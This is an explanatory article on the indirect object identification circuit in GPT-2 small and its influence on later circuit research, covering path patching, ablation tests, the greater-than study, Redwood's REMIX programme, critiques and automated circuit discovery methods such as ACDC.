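# The influence of Kevin Wang's indirect object identification paper on circuit research in language models

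## What did the IOI paper find, and how?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence that contains two names, one of them repeated, with the name that appears only once. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a text-predicting model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this easily. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's internal components and described what each group of components contributes.

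The IOI paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms in a trained neural network's weights. Researchers in this field often look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that each carry out one behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, most earlier work either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger models in broad terms. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a video reading recorded with three of the paper's authors, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda counted the IOI circuit as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

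All five authors (Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt) worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, and Steinhardt also worked at UC Berkeley. Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founders, discussed the organisation's history with Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026. He described his own part as advice to look for "the biggest circuit ever" and credited the paper itself to "Rowan Wang". The record of the conference version, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), lists the first author as Kevin Ro Wang. The two are almost certainly the same person, because the forum account RowanWang lists the essay on lessons from the IOI project among its own posts.

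### The model, the sentences and the score

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (a common first name is usually one token) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads (144 in all), which move information from one position to another, followed by an MLP, which processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP both add their outputs to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

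At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives. The head then adds a mix of the values from these positions, weighted by attention, to the residual stream. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one by changing where the later head attends, through its queries or keys, or what information it moves, through its values.

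The first clause of every IOI sentence contains two names, and one of them appears again in the second clause. The repeated name is the subject, S ("John"), and the other is the indirect object, IO ("Mary"). Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling the slots with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each template came in both name orders, so the right answer was sometimes the first name and sometimes the second. Most templates involve giving something, but in two of them one person says something to the other after a long argument.

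The paper's main measure was the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Anything that raises both names equally, such as the grammatical cue that a person should follow "to", cancels out. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It gave IO the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of IO was 49%, because the model also assigns some probability to continuations other than the names in the sentence.

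For comparison, Wang et al. put three unrelated names into the same templates, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing in the prompt singles out one recipient. They used these three-name prompts as the corrupted prompts in most of their experiments.

### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues chose the IOI task partly because a short algorithm solves it: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. The circuit they describe implements something close to this algorithm.

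In the sentence about Mary and John, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Other heads produce the same result indirectly. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous token heads record that the preceding token was "John". Induction heads at the second "John" use that record to attend to "went". Interpretability researchers already knew that induction heads help continue repeated text. After the sequence A B … A, such a head raises the score of B. In the IOI circuit, their output mainly marks the location of the first "John", a use nobody had described before.

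The signal is now at the second "John", but the model has to produce its answer at the last word, "to". S-inhibition heads, which are active at "to", carry the signal there by attending to the second "John". They alter the queries of the next group, the name mover heads, so that these attend less to "John". The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

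| Class | Heads (layer.head, counted from 0) | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that S has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition through the token after the first S |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from S |
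| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the name when the regular name movers are off |

The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. The authors speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The 2022 text gives a total of 26 heads, and its appendix lists exactly those in the table. The abstract of the 2023 conference version gives 28, still in seven classes.

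### Tracing the circuit back from the output

The basic tool behind these findings is activation patching, which means replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. This isn't precise enough to trace a circuit, because it combines the effects of every route through which the component acts. A head in layer 3 might matter only because a head in layer 8 reads its output, and activation patching can't separate that route from the others. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which restricts the replacement to chosen routes. They used it to test whether a "sender" head directly affects a "receiver" (another head's queries, keys or values, or the final output).

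1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the matching three-name prompt, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, giving the sender its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its original output. The MLPs and the layer norms (rescaling steps inside the network) compute afresh.
3. Record what arrives at the receiver. With all the other heads fixed, the change can have travelled only straight along the residual stream or through MLPs.
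4. Run the IOI sentence a last time with the recorded values placed in the receiver, let everything downstream compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls sharply, the route from sender to receiver matters for the task. Each measurement was an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. With the final output as receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They called the first group name movers and the second negative name movers. To check that name movers copy names, they computed what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

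Wang and colleagues patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four important heads in layers 7 and 8, which they called S-inhibition heads. Patching into those heads' values revealed two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, and patching into the induction heads' keys revealed the two previous token heads. Three weaker heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, appeared only when they patched into the S-inhibition heads' keys. They labelled these heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns were diffuse.

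What do the S-inhibition heads actually pass on? It could be the name itself ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the fourth word"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one kind of information pointed the wrong way while the other stayed correct, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into normal runs. The baseline logit difference was 3.55. Reversing the name information reduced it to 1.77, and reversing the position information took it to −0.99, at which point the model favoured "John". Reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits these results well:

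logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 when the name is unrelated. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name, and the average error is 7% of the baseline. The position information comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering it in their outputs produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Heads in GPT-2 small thus pass each other pointers to a word, much as a program can pass a memory address instead of the data stored there.

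The evidence is weaker for the early heads than for the name movers. On sequences of random tokens, the main duplicate token, induction and previous token heads showed the attention patterns their names imply. But Wang and colleagues did not have time for further checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads, and they did not work out how induction heads produce a position signal.

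### Switching heads off

Path patching shows which routes matter. Testing whether the heads found this way suffice requires switching off everything else, and the result depends on the method. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. They chose it over the more obvious method of setting the output to zero because they found zeroing noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's usual average output as a constant.

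The choice of reference set thus determines what the ablation removes. Averaging a duplicate token head's output over ordinary IOI sentences removes the information about which name is repeated. But the average still indicates that some name is repeated, because that is true of every IOI sentence, so the supposedly disabled head keeps helping with the task. Averaging over the three-name prompts removes this information too. Wang et al. also averaged within each template separately, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

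In one of these knockouts, Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other late heads, which normally contribute little, now supplied the name, and the negative name movers became less negative (10.7 even began to help). The researchers named eight of the newly active heads backup name movers. Four of them behave much like regular name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to S. The researchers included every head outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2%. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary, so the count of 26 heads is less exact than it looks.

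Wang and his colleagues suggest that backup heads may result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity, though they did not test this. Because of backup heads, removing a component can be a misleading way to measure its importance. A researcher who deleted the name movers and saw a 5% drop could easily have concluded that they hardly matter.

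### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness requires the circuit's average logit difference to be close to the full model's when every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. The test left all the MLPs intact, so the 87% is for the 26 heads together with every MLP in the model.

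To explain why faithfulness can mislead, Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel, either of which can produce the answer alone. Someone who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism. The paper's second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the model to remain alike when the same heads are removed from both: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If K is all of C₁ in the imaginary case, the proposed circuit is left empty and scores nothing, while the model still succeeds through C₂.

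The minimality criterion requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit heads such that, once K is removed, removing that head as well makes a clear difference. K is removed first because parts of a circuit can be redundant. If a circuit includes two redundant parts, C₁ and C₂, removing a piece of C₁ changes nothing until C₂ is removed.

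The IOI circuit passed the minimality test. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value under a suitable K, though the weakest backup heads barely cleared that threshold.

Whether the circuit appeared complete depended on how Wang and his colleagues chose which heads to remove. They tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then measuring the gap between their scores. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Randomly chosen subsets produced small gaps, and so did removing whole classes of heads. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The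 researchers could not interpret the way these sets mixed classes, so the search showed that their account was incomplete but not what was missing.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness is a weak test on its own. Wang et al. built a naive circuit from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and the three fuzzy heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46, so by faithfulness alone the naive circuit would be the better explanation. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the naive circuit and the full model left the model doing much better than the circuit. The 26-head circuit held up better on these tests, though the two circuits failed about equally badly under the greedy search, the hardest test.

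### What the circuit predicts, and what it leaves out

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their explanation predicted new behavior. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after John and Mary are introduced and before John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary IOI sentences, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

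The prediction held, but the success was modest. The authors concede that a person could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. The model still chose the right name more than three-quarters of the time, although a rule of discarding repeated names would have left it with nothing to output. On these sentences, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the analysis does not cover that behaviour.

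The largest gap is the MLPs, whose inner workings Wang et al. did not analyze. Disabling the first layer's MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Disabling any one of the others has little effect, but disabling all eleven together brings the logit difference down to −1.1. The MLPs are therefore essential to the task, yet the circuit assigns them no role. The paper also doesn't explain the layer norms or what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second occurrence of the subject, a step on which the rest of the mechanism depends.

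Three of the authors acknowledged that much remained open when they joined Nanda for the walkthrough. Variengien's follow-up questions included how the model encodes the position signal and whether dropout really produces the backup heads. Conmy pointed to GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that performs IOI through a composition of MLPs. Wang and colleagues found another sparse set of heads acting directly on the output in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, but some of those heads attended to neither name.

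## How did the paper become a model for other circuit studies?

Before the IOI paper came out, Redwood Research already wanted to analyse other behaviours in the same way. In *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*, the team asked the public to suggest behaviours of GPT-2 small that the team could try to explain.

The team looked for a behaviour that met three conditions. It should occur in the kind of text the model was trained on, ideally in a form that a simple search pattern can find. A simple rule should give the right answer. GPT-2 small should follow that rule, at least enough to give the expected answer a fairly high probability. Acronyms fitted well. After "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (", the model continues with "BGA", and the rule is to join the first letters of the capitalised words. IOI fitted less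 well because it is harder to search for only the sentences that involve it. Other candidates included guessing an email address from a name and an employer, making a verb agree with a distant subject, and numbering the next citation in a text.

### REMIX

Besides looking for behaviours to study, Redwood soon began recruiting people to do interpretability research. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) announced a paid research programme in Berkeley for that winter. They expected to accept 30 to 50 participants, each for at least a month. Applicants needed some programming and linear algebra but no background in interpretability.

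At that point Redwood had a detailed account of IOI in one small model and didn't know how often its findings would apply to other models or tasks. Finding more circuits would help answer that. Nadeau and colleagues also thought each new study might reveal something surprising, such as the IOI circuit's use of pointers to a word's position. Redwood also hoped to find people to hire and to practise running a large research project.

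The plan began with a week of training. Participants would learn Redwood's software for intervening on a model's computations, replicate known results about induction heads, and practise causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing is Redwood's method of testing an explanation by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should not matter. On the Friday, participants would replicate some of the IOI results. Small groups would then each investigate behaviours, probably mostly in GPT-2 small.

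Nadeau and colleagues planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research that participants submitted for internal review, though participants could use any technique to explore. They argued that interpretability research had been hard to spread across many people because, without a clear standard of evidence, nobody could reliably review so many explanations. They acknowledged that causal scrubbing can reject an explanation but can't confirm one.

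All of this was written before the programme started, and there is much less information about what happened next. Redwood Research confirms on its website that REMIX lasted a month and first ran in the winter of 2022–23, but its page on the programme mostly repeats the aims in the announcement. Published research is better evidence of what participants did.

### The greater-than circuit

The clearest product of REMIX is a study of how GPT-2 small compares numbers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Hanna and Liu did their work as part of REMIX, and Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, supervised it.

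Hanna and colleagues generated the sentences from a single template, using 120 nouns for things that can last, such as wars, dynasties and pilgrimages, and start years from the twelfth to eighteenth centuries. GPT-2 small's tokenizer splits most of these years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so the next token the model predicts completes the second year. They left out years such as 1700, which are a single token.

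An IOI sentence has one right name and one wrong one, so a logit difference between the two is a natural score. Here dozens of answers are right and dozens are wrong. If YY is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit answer y, the main score is

probability difference = sum of p(y) for y > YY − sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY

The first score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered "99" would do well on it, so a second score tests whether the model uses the start year. This score is the probability of YY + 1 minus that of YY − 1, and it averaged 6.0%.

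For the corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to "01". A component that normally makes years after 32 more likely will then do the same for years after 01, including many wrong ones, so patching in its output from the corrupted prompt should lower the score noticeably.

The search followed the IOI paper closely. Hanna and colleagues first used path patching to find the components that act directly on the output, which were the MLPs of the last four layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) and one attention head, 9.1. MLPs cannot access earlier positions, so attention heads must bring them the start year. To find these heads, the researchers patched paths into each MLP, one at a time, starting with the last. They found six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit.

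At the last position, the heads attend to the start year and copy it to that position. Hanna and colleagues translated each component's output directly into scores for possible next tokens. The heads' outputs gave the start year the highest score. MLPs 9 and 10 raised the scores of exactly the years after it, and MLP 11 raised those of roughly the first fifty. MLP 8 works mostly through the later MLPs. Corrupting its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, while corrupting its routes through the other MLPs lowered it by 39%.

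To test the whole circuit, they ran the model on the corrupted prompt everywhere except along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. When they instead corrupted the circuit and ran the rest of the model on the real prompt, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. The components outside the circuit could not do the task without it. This result is more reassuring than the one Wang and colleagues got when they disabled the IOI name movers, where backup heads made up most of the loss. But Wang and colleagues disabled only three heads, while this experiment corrupted a whole circuit.

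| | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | Three unrelated names | Start year ending in 01 |
| Score | Logit of the right name minus logit of the wrong name | Probability of the right years minus probability of the wrong years |
| Circuit | 26 heads | 7 heads and 4 MLPs |
| Rest of the model during the test | Heads mean-ablated, all MLPs left on | Run on the corrupted prompt |
| Share of performance recovered | 87% | 89.5% |

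The two percentages in the last row aren't comparable, because the tests used different scores and different ways of switching off the rest of the model. The greater-than test is stricter about MLPs, which the IOI test left on. But the seven heads in the greater-than test ran on the real prompt, so it doesn't check whatever the earlier layers do to prepare the start year for them. Hanna and colleagues checked the circuit with path patching, although Redwood had planned to make causal scrubbing the standard for REMIX.

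### Inside the MLPs, and beyond the template

Hanna and colleagues went beyond the IOI paper mainly by studying MLPs, whose inner workings Wang and colleagues had left unexplained. They examined the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10 one by one and found that most hardly matter for the task. No single neuron can do the comparison, because greater activity only makes a neuron push harder on the same set of output years, while the right set changes with the start year. But the ten most important neurons, added together, give a rough version of greater-than.

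The study locates the comparison in particular MLPs but leaves open how their neurons carry it out. In the inputs to the MLPs, the start years lie in order around a curve, which looks like a structure a comparison could use, but deleting the dimensions that contain this curve changed performance very little. A more thorough method, which removes all the information about the year that a linear classifier could read from the heads' outputs, lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%.

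Hanna and colleagues then tested whether their circuit also worked on other tasks, a question the IOI paper had barely touched. The original circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", 88.9% on a price range for luxury goods, and only 67.8% on a rising list of years. Adding one MLP and two heads raised the last figure to 90.3%.

The failures are at least as informative as the successes. Given "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small should predict a smaller number, but it uses the same circuit and predicts a larger one. It makes the same mistake with years BC. The circuit would help with "17YY is smaller than 17", but there the model uses other components and repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general grasp of arithmetic. The circuit could still be a lookup table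 of which years follow which.

The paper includes instructions for applying its method to other problems, and its first author, Hanna, went on to do so. In *Google PhD Fellowship*, Hanna describes greater-than as the first application of circuits to mathematics. Hanna also lists later projects that used circuits to find components responsible for gender bias, follow how mechanisms emerge during training, and compare the parts of a model that handle different linguistic abilities.

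In a more recent study, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire returned to the greater-than task. It used cross-layer transcoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. These are networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Goodfire trained them on GPT-2 small and looked for the features that mattered most when the start year was 1711.

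Many of these features favoured larger numbers, much as the neurons in the original study did, and finding them didn't require the hand-designed interventions that Hanna and colleagues had needed. But the top feature for the answer "18" mainly raised numbers above 60, largely regardless of the start year, so it could support "62" even after 1790. Another feature had an effect only when the start year was 11. One raised even numbers after odd ones, and another raised multiples of five.

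Goodfire's re-examination makes it more plausible that the tidy comparison at the level of whole MLPs is a sum of many partial rules, but it does not show that the original circuit was wrong. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, which makes narrow features around 11 more likely to appear. Goodfire suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The score it gave each feature also ignores interactions with other features, and often did not match the ordinary text in which the feature was most active.

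### IOI as a teaching exercise

Other researchers learned the method from IOI itself. Nanda's recorded walkthrough with three of the paper's authors begins with an hour-long overview. In the second part, they read the paper together and go through its techniques. Nanda pointed viewers to the paper's code, including a notebook that runs the key experiments, and to EasyTransformer, Nanda's library for studying the insides of language models. Another notebook, by Nanda, showed what a first exploration of any such task could look like, so newcomers could start from working code. Viewers who wanted to go further could apply to REMIX, which Nanda also advertised.

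Nanda added a list of possible projects. Some, such as acronyms and email addresses, were already on Redwood's list. Others were new, including counting the objects in a sentence and explaining how GPT-2 comes to know some people's contact details. Variengien and Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI paper, proposed more work on its circuit. Variengien wanted to know what the name movers and duplicate token heads do outside IOI. Conmy noted that a family of models trained at Stanford all seemed to perform IOI in the same way, which would let researchers watch the circuit develop during training.

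EasyTransformer later became TransformerLens. ARENA, a training course for people who want to work on AI safety, adopted IOI as an exercise. The task suits teaching because the model is small, the right answer is always clear, and students can compare their findings with a published circuit.

### The streetlight objection

The features that make IOI a good exercise may also make it unrepresentative of what language models do. Buck Shlegeris raised this concern himself in the REMIX announcement by Nadeau and colleagues, calling the approach "streetlight interpretability", after the fallacy of searching only where the light is good. Redwood had picked these behaviours because it expected them to be easy to explain, and its public call asked for tasks with a simple rule. Shlegeris suspected that such tasks were the exception, and that models mostly get their results from "huge piles of correlations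 and heuristics". When Redwood first tried to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found a huge number of small effects, and he guessed that this was more typical than IOI.

Shlegeris thought it reasonable to run the programme anyway, starting with a part of the problem that was probably solvable, while Redwood also looked for methods that might reach further. He still found each new example useful, though he could believe that he would learn less from each one after ten or so more. He admitted that part of the reason for running the programme was to train people and learn to run large projects. He estimated that the research alone would justify the programme, but he saw strong reasons to doubt that estimate.

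The greater-than study addresses only part of the objection. Hanna and colleagues extended circuit analysis to MLPs and to a task with many right answers. But they also designed a simple task, and even there they could not fully explain how the model makes the comparison.

Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt gave a harsher verdict in their January 2026 podcast. Greenblatt had led the work on "is" and "was" at Redwood, using models of two to four layers. He chose the question because it accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's prediction error, whether or not it would be easy to explain. He rewrote the models as sums of terms, starting with the effect of each word alone and then adding corrections for pairs of words and larger combinations. He also read an enormous amount of web text to work out what the terms were doing.

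Greenblatt found many small heuristics. For example, one gave a word slightly more attention if it was capitalised, and another term subtracted part of that effect. He saw no clear way to write it all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics other than training another model. Most of this research was never published, so the evidence is largely his and Shlegeris's recollection. Greenblatt also cautioned that the results may not fully transfer to larger models, though his impression was that size mostly doesn't help.

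Greenblatt drew a sharper version of the streetlight objection from this work. He argued that researchers choose easy behaviours and then also break models down in ways that bring out the parts they can understand. An experiment may show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour without showing how much of the behaviour it explains, and many other mechanisms may each account for a small part of the rest. This second criticism applies less to the IOI and greater-than papers than to many others, since both report how much of the model's performance their circuits recover. But those figures only cover sentences built from the researchers' own templates.

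Doubts at Redwood had grown before REMIX began. In late 2022, causal scrubbing gave unimpressive scores to several explanations that Redwood's researchers had thought were good. Greenblatt remembers being much more pessimistic even before the programme, and feeling that the published literature had implied more understanding than there really was. Shlegeris recalls walking around the empty classroom during a week's break in the middle of the programme, wondering whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much effort. The announcement had already included his reservations, but it also called the field one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover.

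Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, was still fairly positive about this research in 2023. Replying to public criticism of Redwood, he called causal scrubbing the organisation's most significant output so far and "substantially more important" than the IOI paper. He also said Redwood's biggest mistake had been growing too quickly.

By the time of the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt agreed that Redwood should basically not have worked on interpretability at all. Their reasons were partly specific to Redwood. Shlegeris thought its strength was working out what would help most with limited time and resources, and Greenblatt thought they made many of their mistakes because they were not very good researchers and had poor rules of thumb for what to prioritise and when to give up. Shlegeris said that if they were going to study models' internals, they should have looked at many things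 and reported whatever was interesting, like biologists with the first microscope. He still credited the IOI paper with moving the field forward, if only by showing that circuits are not always as neat as researchers would like.

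## How did IOI become a test for automated circuit discovery?

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, choosing each patching experiment in the light of the one before. Arthur Conmy, one of the paper's authors, then tried to give that work to an algorithm, in a project that Redwood supported through REMIX. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, began by setting out the procedure that the IOI study, the greater-than study and others like them had followed:

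1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produces it, and a score for how well the model performs.
2. Decide how finely to divide the model (into heads and MLPs, say, or into single neurons) and draw it as a graph of components joined by edges.
3. Patch activations over and over, removing every component and connection that the behaviour doesn't need.

Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates only step 3. Researchers still have to pick the task and work out what the surviving components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) still describes explaining the components as largely human work and proposes a benchmark for AI agents that might take it over.

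### How ACDC prunes a model

All heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, so each has an edge to every later component. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of these edges. ACDC removes an edge by giving the receiving component the sender's output from a corrupted prompt, while leaving the other edges unchanged.

To measure the damage, ACDC compares the pruned model's predictions with the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

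KL divergence = sum over all tokens y of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

P(y) is the probability that the full model gives to y as the next token, and Q(y) is the probability that the pruned model gives to it. The KL divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike the logit difference, it includes every possible next token and can be computed without specifying the correct answer.

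ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it removes the incoming edges one at a time and reruns the model after each removal. If the KL divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out; otherwise, it puts the edge back.

Suppose a model has three components, A, B and C, in that order, and the threshold is 0.05. The numbers below are invented.

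| Edge tested | KL before | KL without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → output | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Keep |
| B → output | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Delete |
| A → output | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Delete |
| B → C | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 | Delete |
| A → C | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Keep |
| A → B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 | Delete |

The remaining circuit is A → C → output. Deleting A → B doesn't change the output because B no longer has a route to it. The final divergence, 0.07, exceeds the threshold because the threshold limits each deletion, not their total. The order of testing can also change the result, as Conmy and colleagues found on one of their tasks.

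### The hand-found circuit as an answer key

To test whether ACDC had found the right edges, Conmy and colleagues treated circuits that people had already found by hand as the correct answers. They counted every edge in the hand-found circuit as a positive and every other edge in the model as a negative, which turned circuit discovery into a classification test.

This required a list of edges, which the IOI paper doesn't quite supply because its diagram connects classes of heads rather than individual heads. Wherever the diagram had an arrow, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the other. They also included all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. The resulting reference list has 1,041 edges.

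They then ran ACDC at many thresholds. A lower threshold keeps more edges, both correct and incorrect. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of reference edges the method keeps against the share of other edges it keeps by mistake. The area under this curve summarizes the trade-off in one number. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods they adapted from earlier work. Subnetwork Probing learns by gradient descent which components it can switch off. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components using gradients. These are the areas for the edges of the IOI circuit:

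| Score used, and what replaces removed activations | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference, corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| KL divergence, zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference, zeros | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC performs best under its recommended settings, but HISP outperforms it under the other three. The recommended settings are also not best for every model. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

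The logit difference is a problematic metric because a pruned model can score higher on it than the full model. GPT-2 small had a logit difference of about 4 on these sentences, while some pruned versions exceeded 15. The negative name movers lower the right answer's logit, so pruning to raise the logit difference should remove them first, and ACDC never recovered them with this metric. With KL divergence, ACDC found them, but only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 edges and included several heads that the IOI paper doesn't list, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

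At a higher threshold, ACDC kept only nine heads, which were all in the hand-found circuit and were together sufficient for the task. The run took eight minutes on one graphics processor and used 50 sentences from a single template.

The paper's headline result is for greater-than, where ACDC selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC left out about three-quarters of them. This very clean result also came from a setting that performs poorly overall. The run used the probability difference as its score, and with that score ACDC's area under the curve for greater-than, across all thresholds, was only 0.461, against 0.853 with KL divergence.

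### Attribution patching

ACDC is slow. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, it needs a separate forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for every edge. A much cheaper estimate came from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of an unfinished project at Anthropic:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient of the metric

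The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. An activation is a list of numbers, so the multiplication is done entry by entry and the results are added up. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. These three passes replace the roughly 32,000 that ACDC would need to test each edge in GPT-2 small. Nanda estimated that, for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this method would be 30,000 times faster than activation patching, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because nobody has to do activation patching so exhaustively.

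Nanda used IOI to check gradient-based estimates of activation patching against real activation patching in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values, and they recovered the broad outline of the circuit. They were bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a small one. Nanda recommended using the method to generate hypotheses and then testing them more rigorously.

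A linear estimate can be badly wrong even for a single head. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the metric depends on an activation x through an S-shaped curve, 4 / (1 + e^(−x)). On the clean prompt x is 6, and the metric is 3.99. On the corrupted prompt x is −2, and the metric is 0.48. Patching would lower the metric by 3.51. But the curve is almost flat at x = 6, with a slope of about 0.01. Attribution patching multiplies that slope by the change in x, which is −8, and so estimates a drop of only 0.08. It would miss a component responsible for nearly all of the behaviour. Attention can saturate in this way when a head already gives almost all its attention to one word.

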